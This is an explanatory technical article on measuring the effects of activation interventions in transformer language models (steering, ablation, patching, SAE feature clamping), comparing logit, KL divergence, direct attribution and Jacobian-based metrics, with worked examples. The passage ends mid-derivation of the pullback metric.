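# Measuring what an activation intervention does in a transformer: Jacobian, logit and feature-coordinate metrics

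## What is an activation intervention, and what can be measured about it?

An activation intervention is a change that a researcher makes to a neural network's internal state while the network is running. In a language model, that state consists of activations, long lists of numbers that the model computes from the text so far to predict the next word. The researcher stops the computation partway, overwrites some of these numbers, lets the rest of the model run as usual, and compares the result with what the model produces without the change. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs.

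People intervene on activations either to control a model, for instance to make it more factual or less toxic without retraining it, or to learn what a part of the model is for. *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (Stoehr, Du et al., 2024) describes work on these two goals as parallel literatures. It says that research explaining a model's parts builds on the axiom that a component is influential for a task only if intervening on it meaningfully alters the model's behaviour on that task. Deciding whether a change is meaningful requires a way to measure it, and researchers use several. Some metrics use derivatives of the rest of the model at the activation, some compare output probabilities, and some express the change in a dictionary of learned features. These metrics can give conflicting results for the same intervention, usually because they measure different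 things.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes each vocabulary entry's probability of coming next. To generate text, a program picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the architecture of "decoder-only" transformers, which include the GPT models.

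The model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. Each token position then has its own vector, with the same number of entries throughout the model. In GPT2-XL, an older and fairly small model, the vector has 1,600 entries and passes through 48 layers. Each layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that all the layers communicate through and that does no processing itself.

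Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions. At a given position it takes a weighted average of vectors computed from the streams at that position and all earlier ones (never later ones), with weights that themselves depend on the contents of the streams, and it adds the result to the stream. It does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. The MLP block, also known as the feedforward block, handles one position at a time: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the product to the stream. For layer ℓ at one position:

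h_mid = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(streams at this and earlier positions)

h_ℓ = h_mid + MLP_ℓ(h_mid)

Modern models also normalize the input of each block and the output of the last layer, which these two lines leave out. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives the common version, RMS normalization, as N(h) = Γh / r(h), where r(h) is the root mean square of the entries of h and Γ is a diagonal matrix of learned gains. Because N divides by r(h), adding the same vector to h changes N(h) less when the entries of h are large.

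Finally the model multiplies by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The products are the logits z, one raw score per token, and the softmax function turns them into the output distribution p:

z = W_U N(h_final),  p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If every logit rises by the same amount, p does not change, so only the differences between logits affect the model's output.

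### One operation under several names

An activation intervention replaces the activation h at a chosen point in the model with another vector h′, and the later layers then run on h′. Stoehr and colleagues define an intervention point by its layer, token position and site, which may be the output of an attention block, the output of an MLP block or the residual stream. Here, h is a residual stream activation unless otherwise specified. Ferrando and colleagues express the intervention with the do-operator of causal inference, which marks a variable that the experimenter sets directly. The prompt, the weights and all earlier activations stay the same, so any difference in the output comes from the replacement.

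Every such replacement has the form

h′ = h + αv

where v is a direction and α a strength. When v has length 1, α is simply the distance that the activation moves. The named techniques differ in where α and v come from.

| Technique | What the researcher does | Change in h |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | adds a chosen direction v at a chosen strength | αv |
| Scaling | multiplies h by a number s | (s − 1)h |
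| Zero ablation | replaces h with zeros | −h |
| Mean ablation | replaces h with its average h̄ over a dataset | h̄ − h |
| Directional ablation | removes the component of h along a unit vector v | −(vᵀh)v |
| Patching | inserts the activation h̃ from another prompt | h̃ − h |
| Feature clamping | sets the coefficient a of a feature direction d to a value c | (c − a)d |

A steering vector v is often a difference in means, the average activation on texts that express a concept minus the average on texts that don't. The researcher fixes v in advance and adds the same αv on every prompt. For the interventions in all the other rows, the change depends on the activation being modified. For example, ablating a feature changes nothing on a prompt where that feature is inactive.

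Ablation removes part of a model's computation. Zeroing an entire residual stream would wipe out nearly everything the model has computed at that position, so researchers usually zero the output of a single head or MLP block, which removes only that contribution from the stream. Mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a dataset, is a bit gentler. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that an activation of zero isn't special, and that the dataset average is a slightly more principled stand-in for "no information".

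Patching is more selective than ablation. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves an activation, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with the saved activation in place of the original and measures the logits for "Paris" and "Rome". The original activation may carry many facts, such as that the text is English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablation destroys all of them, while patching from the Louvre prompt changes only what differs between the two sentences, which is the landmark. Inserting an activation from a corrupted prompt into a clean run tests whether the original activation was necessary for the behaviour, and inserting a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether it was sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and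 Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

Patching can also replace only part of an activation. If u is a unit vector, the researcher can replace the component of h along u with that of h̃ and keep the rest of h, which changes h by (uᵀh̃ − uᵀh)u.

Feature clamping requires a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a trained dictionary that approximates an activation as a weighted sum of a few feature directions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., 2024) splits the residual stream h into this sum and the remaining error, changes one feature's coefficient from a to a chosen value c, leaves the error unchanged, and runs the later layers on the new total. This adds (c − a)d to h, where d is the feature's direction, so clamping is steering along d with a strength that varies from prompt to prompt because a does.

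That equivalence fails when an implementation feeds the modified reconstruction back into the model without the error term. The model then also loses the part of h that the dictionary missed, which is a second, unintended intervention. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) avoids this by adding the feature's direction directly to the stream. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, also avoid it by keeping the error term. They write steering, zero ablation and mean ablation as one operation, H → H + Δ(H), where H collects the activations at all positions after the first.

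The literature uses these terms more loosely than the table suggests. According to *Causal Abstraction* (2023), some authors also use "activation patching" for ablations, and some use it for transformations closer to steering. The paper proposes reserving the term for inserting an activation from another run, which is how the table uses it.

### Three places to read the effect

Once the intervention point is fixed, the rest of the model is a function f that maps h to the logits, z = f(h). The function depends on the prompt because attention in the later layers also uses activations at other positions.

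One can estimate the effect from the slope of f. The Jacobian J = ∂z/∂h contains the derivative of each logit with respect to each entry of h, with one row per vocabulary token and one column per entry. The product Jv is the rate at which each logit changes as h starts to move along v. Researchers can compute Jv without intervening, because J is evaluated on the unmodified run.

One can also measure an intervention's effect on the output by running the model twice, once with the intervention and once without. One then compares f(h + αv) with f(h), or the probability distributions that softmax produces from them.

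The remaining option is to measure the change inside the model in feature coordinates, the coefficients of an activation (or of its change) in a set of feature directions. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a patching experiment can use an SAE feature or the projection onto a probe, a classifier trained on activations, as its metric. At the layer of the intervention, the change in coordinates depends only on h, αv and the dictionary, so it measures only what the researcher added. At a later layer, it also depends on how the intervening layers transform the change, but it still doesn't measure the effect on the output.

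### Where the numbers can part

Start with the size of the change. The Jacobian describes f in the immediate neighbourhood of h, where

f(h + αv) ≈ f(h) + αJv

and the error of this approximation vanishes as α goes to zero. But steering vectors can be long, and patching moves the activation all the way from h to h̃. Attention weights, the nonlinear functions in the MLP blocks and the normalization steps all bend f along the way, so the slope at the start may be a poor guide to where the logits end up. Guo and colleagues keep two quantities apart for this reason, the first-order effect of an edit, which they call its attribution, and the finite effect that the full edit produces.

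A change in the residual stream also reaches the output by many routes. The final stream is h plus everything the later blocks add, so the intervention changes it by

αv + Σ (changes in the outputs of later blocks)

The direct logit effect is the result of passing only the added vector αv through the unembedding. The total logit change also includes the changes αv causes in the outputs of later blocks, which may amplify the added vector, cancel it, or turn it into something else. Path patching, which lets a change affect only one chosen downstream component, can separate the direct route from the routes through later blocks. The Jacobian covers all the routes, but only to first order. Two metrics that are both linear in v can therefore disagree if one of them ignores the later layers.

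A measurement from one prompt may not hold for another, because J depends on h and on the rest of the prompt. The same v can raise a token's logit in one sentence and lower it in another. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* averages derivatives over token positions and a thousand prompts. It argues that a single-prompt Jacobian mixes the model's general disposition to put a concept into words with the particular use of that concept in the current context, and that averaging isolates the disposition. However, averaging also makes effects with opposite signs cancel. The averaged Jacobian maps h to the final-layer residual stream, whereas J maps it to the logits.

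An intervention can shift the output distribution a long way without producing the intended effect. For example, a vector meant to make the model write French might make it fill the page with punctuation instead. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) uses "capacity" for the output's sensitivity to movement along v, and "alignment" for whether that movement favours the intended concept. Stoehr and colleagues make a related distinction. For the prompt "Rome is in", they count an intervention as effective if it flips the model's preference between "France" and "Italy", and as faithful if it leaves unrelated tokens alone. An intervention that causes a large shift in the distribution could be effective without being faithful.

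Lastly, the effect may appear only at later tokens, because attention carries a change at one position to every position after it. For example, a vector connected with refusal might leave the next token unchanged but alter the tenth. Shafran and Geva account for this by taking a separate Jacobian for the logits at each later position and adding up the effects. Those derivatives hold the text fixed. During generation, the intervention can also change which token comes next, after which the text diverges from what the model would have generated without the intervention.

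### A vector that detects without steering

Suppose French text raises two entries of h together, h₁ and h₂, but the later layers use only h₂. If v is the unit vector along h₁, then vᵀh detects French perfectly. Adding αv to the activation on an English prompt raises the coordinate along v by α, which at this layer looks like a strong French signal. But Jv is zero and the logits don't change (normalization aside), so the model continues in English.

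Both measurements in the toy model are correct, but someone who checked only the feature coordinate would wrongly think the steering had worked, and someone who checked only the logits might wrongly conclude that v has nothing to do with French. Real models are more complicated, but *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) and *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) both report that the direction that best detects a behaviour need not be the one that changes it.

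## How is an intervention's effect on the logits measured?

Subtracting the logits of a normal run from those of a run with the intervention gives one number for every token in the vocabulary. The researcher has to reduce these to a single number, and every way of doing so leaves something out. The direct logit effect is often useful because it needs no run with the intervention and so takes little compute, but it can be badly wrong.

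### Direct effect and total change

Take an intervention that adds αv to the residual stream h. The total logit change is

Δz_total = f(h + αv) − f(h)

where f is the rest of the model, including whatever the later blocks do in response to αv. The direct logit effect holds those blocks' outputs fixed:

Δz_direct = W_U Γ αv / r(h_final)

Here Γ and r are the gains and the root mean square of the final normalization, and h_final is the final stream of the unmodified run. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) takes the two terms from causal inference, where a direct effect is the effect that remains when the experimenter resets every other variable to its original value. An intervention at an earlier token position therefore has no direct effect on the next-token logits, because only attention can carry the change across positions.

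The formula for the direct effect uses the scale r from the unmodified run, although adding αv changes the final stream and so changes its scale. Freezing the old value keeps the direct effect linear: doubling α doubles it, and the effects of several vectors add up. Recomputing the scale is closer to what the model really does. Let c be the sum of the changes in the later blocks' outputs, r the old scale and r′ the new one. Then

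Δz_total = (r/r′ − 1) z + (r/r′) W_U Γ (αv + c) / r

and setting c = 0, with r′ recomputed to match, gives the direct effect with a recomputed scale. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive this form for the ablation of an attention head in the last layer. The term with z is easy to overlook. It rescales every logit the model already had, whether or not v has anything to do with that token.

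A small change in scale can substantially alter an intervention's effect on a logit. Suppose a token's logit is 15 and an ablation removes a head that contributed 0.5 to it. If the ablation shrinks the stream so that r/r′ = 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, less than half the expected drop of 0.5.

Rushing and Nanda found such shrinkage in Pythia-160M. For one head, they examined the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was largest. Resample ablation, which replaces the head's output with its output on unrelated text, shrank the scale on 91% of these tokens, mean ablation on 99%, and zero ablation on all of them. Zero-ablating another head, which had no attention or MLP block after it, sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been pushing that logit up. Only the normalization could have caused this. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding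 zero ablation, or freezing the normalization while ablating.

A long steering vector usually has the opposite effect. It makes the stream larger, so r/r′ drops below 1 and the existing logit differences shrink, which by itself flattens the output distribution. Because the normalized stream depends only on the stream's direction, not its length, the direct effect levels off as α grows if the scale is recomputed, but grows linearly if the scale is frozen.

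### Logits need a reference point

Since only the differences between logits affect the output, a statement like "the logit of Paris rose by 2" means little on its own: every other logit may have risen by 2 as well. One remedy is to centre the logits by subtracting their average over the vocabulary of V tokens:

ẑ_i = z_i − (1/V) Σ_j z_j

McGrath and colleagues and Rushing and Nanda both centre the logits, subtracting the mean over the vocabulary, before they measure an intervention's effect. Centring removes the arbitrary baseline, but the mean gives equal weight to thousands of tokens that the model would never produce in that context. An intervention that lowers the logits of all those tokens raises the centred logit of "Paris" while barely changing its probability.

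Another remedy is to compare two tokens, in which case the baseline cancels:

z_a − z_b = log(p_a / p_b)

This is the logit difference. In the Colosseum example, it would be the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris".

### From a list of changes to one number

The simplest scalars concern one answer. Besides the logit difference, a researcher can report the answer's log-probability, its probability, or whether it is among the k highest-ranked tokens. These can give very different impressions of the same intervention. Suppose the intervention adds 2 to one token's logit and leaves all the others alone. The token's log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), then rise by exactly 2, and so does its logit difference with every other token. What happens to the other metrics depends on where the token started:

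| Starting probability | New probability | Change in log-probability | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.069 | +1.94 | 0.042 |
| 0.50 | 0.881 | +0.57 | 0.434 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | +0.01 | 0.011 |

The intervention's effect on probability is about six times as large for a token that starts at 0.50 as for one that starts at 0.01, but its effect on log-probability is smaller for the token that starts at 0.50. If a token already has a probability close to 1, both metrics barely change because it has almost no probability left to gain.

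Heimersheim and Nanda regard logits as the more natural unit for this reason. A head that always adds 1 to the logit difference scores 1 on that metric regardless of what the rest of the model contributes, while its effect on probability depends on the baseline. The logit difference is also unaffected by components that raise both answers' logits equally, such as a head that boosts all names when the question is whether the model prefers "Mary" or "John". Probability and log-probability can't distinguish such a head from one that favors the right name, and neither separates raising the right answer from suppressing its rivals.

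The logit difference ignores every token outside the chosen pair, so an intervention could make a third token the top prediction without changing the difference. The metric can also make damage look like partial recovery. Suppose the clean run favours the right answer by 4 and the corrupted run favours the wrong one by 4. A patch that scrambles the model until both answers are equally likely moves the difference from −4 to 0, which scores 0.5 on a scale from 0 (corrupted) to 1 (clean). Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this kind of false positive and recommend checking the two answers separately.

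Top-k accuracy changes only when the correct answer enters or leaves the top k. If ten heads each contribute a little to an answer, the metric may attribute the whole effect to the one that happens to push the answer into the top k. Heimersheim and Nanda consider it a poor choice for exploring which parts of a model matter, but a reasonable one for confirming a finished hypothesis, where the question is whether the model still gets the answer right.

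To cover the whole vocabulary, researchers use the KL divergence:

KL(p‖p′) = Σ_i p_i log(p_i / p′_i)

where p is the distribution without the intervention and p′ the distribution with it. This is zero only if the two are identical. It needs no choice of answer tokens, which makes it useful when there is no obvious right answer. For the same reason, it can't tell an intended change from an unintended one, and it doesn't indicate a direction: steering towards French and steering away from French can have the same KL divergence. For small interventions it grows with the square of α, a relationship that follows from the Jacobian.

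Off-target KL restricts the comparison to tokens outside the concept that the researcher wants to steer. One way to compute it is to delete a set C of concept tokens, rescale the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1 in each run, and take the divergence between the two results. If q and q′ are the rescaled distributions,

KL_off = Σ_(i∉C) q_i log(q_i / q′_i),  q_i = p_i / Σ_(j∉C) p_j

Rescaling is needed because when a concept token gains probability, the other tokens must lose some, and that loss would otherwise count as a side effect. In the example above, where only one logit changes, the KL divergence reaches 0.434 nats while the off-target KL is exactly zero, since the other tokens keep their proportions. A large off-target KL means that the intervention has also changed the other tokens' relative probabilities. Off-target KL doesn't show whether the concept became more likely,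 so it has to accompany a metric that does. It also depends on the list C. If the researcher leaves out a synonym or an alternative spelling, any rise in its probability counts as a side effect.

### How the metric changes the findings

Much of the current practice goes back to *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023), which compared these metrics on the same experiments. One task was indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", GPT-2 small should answer "Mary". The task is a good test case because earlier research had identified which attention heads are involved, including two that lower the correct answer's logit.

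Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", so that the right answer became "John", and then patched in each head's output from the original prompt. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. Both negative heads were detected with the logit difference and with KL divergence, but only one was detected with probability. After the name swap, the model gave the original answer an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. The detection threshold was −0.027, which meant a head had to remove about 90% of the remaining probability to be detected. The missed head scored −0.022.

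To make the problem worse, a further test replaced all three names with unrelated ones, which left the original answer with a probability of 0.0005. Probability now missed both negative heads, while the logit difference still detected them. Probability can't fall below zero, so it barely changes when a component pushes down an answer that is already near zero.

KL divergence isn't a safe replacement, though. Zhang and Nanda defined a patch's effect under this metric as the reduction in divergence from the clean run, so the effect can be positive or negative. But when they corrupted the first two names and kept the third, neither negative head showed up under KL divergence, while both again showed up under logit difference.

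The choice of metric also affects where a function seems to be located. For prompts like "The Eiffel Tower is in", Zhang and Nanda patched the MLP outputs of GPT-2 XL, five neighbouring layers at a time. They compared the total effect at the subject's last token ("Tower") with the total at its middle tokens. When they corrupted the prompt by substituting another landmark, the last token's total was 4.33 times as large measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as large measured by logit difference. When they used random noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token had the larger effect by probability and the middle tokens had the larger effect by logit difference. Unlike in the names task, nobody knows which tokens matter more, so this experiment doesn't show which metric is right.

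Both papers prefer the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda still recommend computing several metrics, because doing so takes almost no extra compute once the model has run, and agreement among them is stronger evidence than any one alone. The logit difference works well for tasks with a clear right and wrong answer, like those in the experiments. It is harder to apply to steering, where "more polite" or "more French" corresponds to no single pair of tokens. Zhang and Nanda's models were small by current standards, with at most 6 billion parameters. The argument that probability can't fall below zero doesn't depend on a model's size, but the particular ratios may.

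### Direct logit attribution

Because the final stream is a sum of the embedding and all the block outputs, the direct effect can also divide an existing logit among the parts of the model. If C_k is the output of component k and w_t is the row of the unembedding matrix for token t, then

z_t = Σ_k w_t Γ C_k / r(h_final)

up to constant bias terms in some models. Each summand is the component's direct logit attribution. One run of the model is enough to compute all of them, and they add up exactly to the logit. The same multiplication applied to a whole intermediate stream is the logit lens.

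These numbers describe the original run, and later components may produce different outputs once a head is ablated. Removing a head that contributes 0.5 to the logit of "Rome" may therefore not lower that logit by 0.5. An early head can also have a large effect without writing anything towards "Rome" itself, for example by marking the Colosseum as a building for later layers to look up. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effects.

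### Self-repair

More surprisingly, McGrath and colleagues found the opposite mismatch. For most layers and prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect on the model's top answer. They had expected the total to be at least as large, since an ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also break later layers that rely on it. They tested a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played, and ablated each layer by replacing its output with its outputs on other prompts.

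They traced the gap to two responses. First, after they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer than before, which they call the Hydra effect. In one example, ablating layer 18 raised the contribution of layer 20. Second, the late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, lowered it less after the ablation. At the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

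How to interpret the direct effect depends on which of the two mechanisms is present. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later MLP block, reacting to the head, subtracts 0.7. Ablating the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The direct effect of 1 overstates the head's role here, because the MLP block cancels most of it even in the intact model. Suppose instead that a backup head adds 0.7 only when the original is missing. The logit again falls by 0.3, but the original head contributes 1 in the intact model, so the ablation understates its role. Because the total change is the same in both cases, a researcher has to examine the later components one by one, with and without the ablation, to distinguish the two mechanisms.

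Rushing and Nanda extended these results to individual heads and ordinary text. They define self-repair as the total logit change minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 but lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Using a million tokens of Pythia-1B's training data, and smaller samples for other models, they found self-repair in many heads in the later layers. It was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens, from almost none to enough to raise the logit above its original value.

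No single mechanism explained the repair. Changes in the final normalization made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda present this figure as a rough indication because they had to cap extreme values to compute it. A few neurons in the last MLP block also accounted for a lot of repair. In Llama-7B, the strongest one made up for at least 10% of the studied head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens examined. It is therefore unrealistic to correct direct attribution with a fixed factor.

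Self-repair is less of a problem when the goal is only to find important components. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that if 70% of a large effect disappears, the remaining 30% is usually still visible. Rushing and Nanda argue that a few components tend to matter far more than the rest, so a search for the important ones will mostly succeed despite self-repair. Self-repair remains a problem for anyone who wants to measure the size of an effect or who studies a component close to the cut-off.

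### Cancellation in ordinary runs

Ablation puts a model in a state that does not occur in training, so self-repair might be an artifact of ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern in runs without any intervention. In five of the seven model families studied (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, but not GPT-2 or Phi), each layer tends to write a vector that partly opposes the previous layer's contribution. The cosine similarity between neighbouring contributions averaged about −0.2 and went as low as −0.4. The opposition was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. The GPT-2 exception matters because much of the older work on activation patching, including Zhang and Nanda's main experiments, used that model.

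To test whether the next layer was reacting to the previous one, they scaled the previous layer's contribution from zero to double its original strength and fed the result to the next layer. The next layer's opposition grew almost in proportion. Doubling a contribution is a form of steering, so this result is relevant to added vectors as well as ablations. They also approximated the next layer by a linear map and examined the 50 directions that carried most of the previous layer's contribution. Many had a response around −1, meaning that the next layer removes one unit for every unit added, while others had a response around +0.5, meaning that it reinforces the contribution. If a vector is added along a direction with a response of −1, its direct logit effect therefore measures a signal that the next layer removes.

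That is strong evidence against assuming that everything written to the stream survives to the end. It is weaker evidence about logits, because Patrawala and colleagues measured similarity between vectors in the stream, and the 50 directions accounted for only a little over 15% of the contribution's variance. They suggest, but haven't tested, that such corrections may explain why steering often requires very large strengths, and that steering might work better along directions the next layer doesn't correct.

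### Attribution against patching in reward models

Nadaf (2026) directly compares the two measurements in *reward-lens*, a software library for reward models. Reward models are language models that output a single score for a text instead of next-token logits, and developers use the scores to train chatbots. The score is a weighted sum of the final stream's entries, so a component's attribution is the same weighted sum of its output's entries. The patching tools follow the conventions of the language-model work and swap activations between a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt.

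Nadaf ranked 64 components, the attention and MLP blocks of 32 layers, by attribution and by patching effect in two 8-billion-parameter models. The rank correlations would be 1 if attribution predicted patching perfectly:

| Type of prompt | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | ArmoRM-Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
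| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On the helpfulness prompt in Skywork, the last three MLP blocks had the highest attributions, but patching them had almost no effect. The largest patching effects came from the first two MLP blocks and the first attention block. Nadaf explains the mismatch by redundancy, with parallel paths compensating for a missing late block, and concludes that attribution is useful for exploration but can't replace patching for causal claims.

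The conclusion agrees with the work on self-repair, but the experiment is too weak to add much evidence. Each correlation in the table comes from a single answer pair, although the study used about 695 pairs per model elsewhere. The two measurements also cover different positions. Attribution covers only the last token, where the model computes the score, while patching replaces a block's output at every token. Replacing the first MLP block's output everywhere changes much of the model's information about the text, so a large effect is expected. Zhang and Nanda noted that the first MLP block in GPT-2 has a large effect on the output whatever the task.

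Redundancy also can't explain why patching the last MLP block did so little, since no later block can compensate. A more likely reason is how the two texts are aligned. The library copies activations position by position up to the length of the shorter answer. If the preferred answer is longer, the patch never reaches its last token, so changing the last block can't affect the score.

The direct reading worked well in another experiment in the same paper. Nadaf added six concept vectors, for qualities such as agreement and verbosity, to the stream at several strengths and measured how fast the score rose with strength. In Skywork, ranking the vectors by their cosine similarity to the score weights gave the same order as ranking them by measured slope. Agreement came first, with a cosine of 0.340 and a slope of 1.002, and hedging came last, with 0.245 and 0.711. The ratio of slope to cosine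 was between 2.8 and 3.0 for all six, as expected when there is little processing between the added vector and the output. In ArmoRM, which combines 19 separate scores with weights that depend on the prompt, the cosines matched the slopes in sign but not in order.

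## What does the Jacobian at one activation say about an intervention?

The Jacobian J includes the responses of the later blocks, which the direct logit effect leaves out, but it is exact only for infinitesimal changes. J and the output distribution p can be used together to estimate how far an intervention will shift p and how much probability a chosen concept will gain.

### Multiplying by J without building it

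With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a residual stream of 4,096 entries, J contains about 410 million derivatives for a single activation in a single prompt. Researchers therefore rarely compute the whole matrix. Instead, they compute its products with vectors using automatic differentiation, which is also used to train networks.

To compute the forward product Jv, the software starts with v at the intervention layer and carries it through the later layers one by one, replacing each operation with its local slope. Since layer k adds its blocks' outputs to the stream, its derivative is I + B_k, where I is the identity matrix and B_k is the derivative of what the blocks add. For an intervention after layer ℓ of L, and logits at the same token position,

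J = W_U N′ (I + B_L) ⋯ (I + B_(ℓ+1))

where N′ is the derivative of the final normalization. Working from right to left, each step multiplies a vector by a matrix, so the software never has to build the product of the matrices. A cruder method is to run the model with a tiny step εv and compute (f(h + εv) − f(h))/ε. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, did this for two models with 8 billion parameters.

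The formula also shows how J is related to the direct logit effect. Setting every B_k to zero removes the later blocks' responses and leaves W_U N′v. For RMS normalization,

N′ = Γ(I − ĥĥᵀ) / r(h_final)

where ĥ is the final stream scaled to length 1. The frozen-scale version of the direct effect has only Γ/r here. The extra term removes whatever part of the change points along the final stream itself, because normalization cancels that part. To first order, then, the Jacobian already accounts for the rescaling that Rushing and Nanda had to separate from the effect of an ablated head.

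The backward product Jᵀu starts at the output instead. The vector u gives each token a weight, and Jᵀu is the gradient of the weighted sum uᵀz with respect to h. If u is +1 for "Rome", −1 for "Paris" and 0 for everything else, one backward pass gives the derivative of that logit difference with respect to all 4,096 entries of h. The two products are consistent with each other:

uᵀ(Jv) = (Jᵀu)ᵀv

Finding one vector's effect on all the token logits takes less compute with the forward product. To compare thousands of vectors by their effect on one logit difference, a researcher would run the backward pass once and take the dot product of the resulting gradient with each vector.

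### A slope predicts changes, not outputs

Jh generally doesn't equal z, because the slope of a curved function at a point doesn't determine its value there. J is therefore not a linear summary of what the rest of the model does to h. To construct a matrix that reproduces the output, Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, treated the attention weights, the normalization scales and the nonlinear gates in the MLP blocks as constants while taking derivatives. Multiplying this "detached" Jacobian by the input embeddings gives the model's final vector with a relative error of about one in a million. However, the match holds only at the input where he computed the matrix, not at nearby ones.

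The Swish function, which many models use in their MLP blocks, shows why. It is x·σ(x), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and its value at x = 2 is 1.762. With σ frozen, the slope is 0.881, and 0.881 × 2 gives 1.762 exactly. The true slope is 1.091, which would give 2.18. But when x increases to 2.1, the function rises by 0.109, as the true slope predicts, whereas the frozen slope predicts 0.088. Measuring an intervention's effect therefore requires the ordinary Jacobian, even though the detached one reconstructs the output better.

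### From logit changes to KL divergence

Jv contains a rate for every token in the vocabulary, including thousands of tokens that have almost no chance of appearing. To find out what happens to the probabilities, one needs the derivative of softmax, F = diag(p) − ppᵀ. For a small logit change Δz it gives

Δp_i ≈ p_i (Δz_i − Σ_j p_j Δz_j)

A token gains probability if its logit rises by more than the probability-weighted average change in logits. Weighting by probability solves the problem with centring logits on the plain vocabulary mean, because tokens the model would never produce barely affect the weighted average.

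The KL divergence follows in a few steps. Let a_i be the change in logit i, and let E stand for an average over tokens weighted by p. The new probabilities are

p′_i = p_i e^(a_i) / E[e^a]

Inserting them into the definition of KL divergence gives an exact expression:

KL(p‖p′) = Σ_i p_i log(p_i / p′_i) = log E[e^a] − E[a]

For small changes, log E[e^a] equals E[a] + ½ Var_p(a) plus terms of third order and higher, where Var_p(a) = E[a²] − E[a]² is the variance of the logit changes. The two E[a] terms cancel, and the variance can be written with F:

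KL(p‖p′) ≈ ½ Var_p(a) = ½ aᵀFa

Finally, the Jacobian supplies the logit changes, a ≈ αJv, so that

KL(p‖p′) ≈ ½ α² vᵀGv,  G = JᵀFJ

Doubling α quadruples the predicted divergence, and reversing the sign of α doesn't change it. The prediction has no term proportional to α because the divergence is zero without an intervention and can't be negative.

The formula approximates both the softmax and the network. The earlier example, in which an intervention raises a single logit by exactly 2, shows only the error from approximating the softmax. For starting probabilities of 0.01, 0.50 and 0.99, the formula predicts 0.020, 0.500 and 0.020 nats, while the true values are 0.042, 0.434 and 0.011. A rise of 2 is therefore too large for a good estimate. If the logit of the token at 0.01 rises by only 0.2, the prediction is about 6% too low.

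### Why G is a covariance, and a pullback metric

For two directions v and w, vᵀGw is the covariance between the logit changes Jv and Jw, with each token weighted by its probability. When v = w, it is the variance of Jv.

Shafran and Geva define capacity as the square root of vᵀGv, which is the standard deviation of the logit changes per unit of movement along v. An intervention of strength 5 along a direction with a capacity of 0.1 should cause a divergence of about ½ × 25 × 0.01 = 0.125 nats.

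In geometry, a metric is a rule that gives a length to every small step from a point. F provides one for steps in the logits, called the Fisher information metric, which makes a step long if it changes the output distribution a lot. The network turns steps in h into steps in the logits, so we can measure a step in h by the length of the logit step it produces. Mathematicians call this "pulling back" the metric, because the network maps forward from h to z while the rule for lengths goes from z to h. The pulled-back metric, G, can give a length of zero to a step that isn't zero. In the toy model where the later layers ignore h₁, any step along h₁ has zero length (normalization aside).

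Wang and colleagues point out that most steering methods implicitly use the Euclidean metric instead. Choosing a unit vector and tuning α treats a step of length 1 as having an equally large effect in every direction.

Wang and colleagues write G in a form that looks different but is the same matrix. Let λ be the normalized final stream, so that z = W_U λ, and let J_λ = ∂λ/∂h. Let H be the covariance of the unembedding rows w_i, again weighted by p:

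H = Σ_i p_i (w_i − w̄)(w_i − w̄)ᵀ = W_Uᵀ F W_U

where w̄ is their average. Because J = W_U J_λ,

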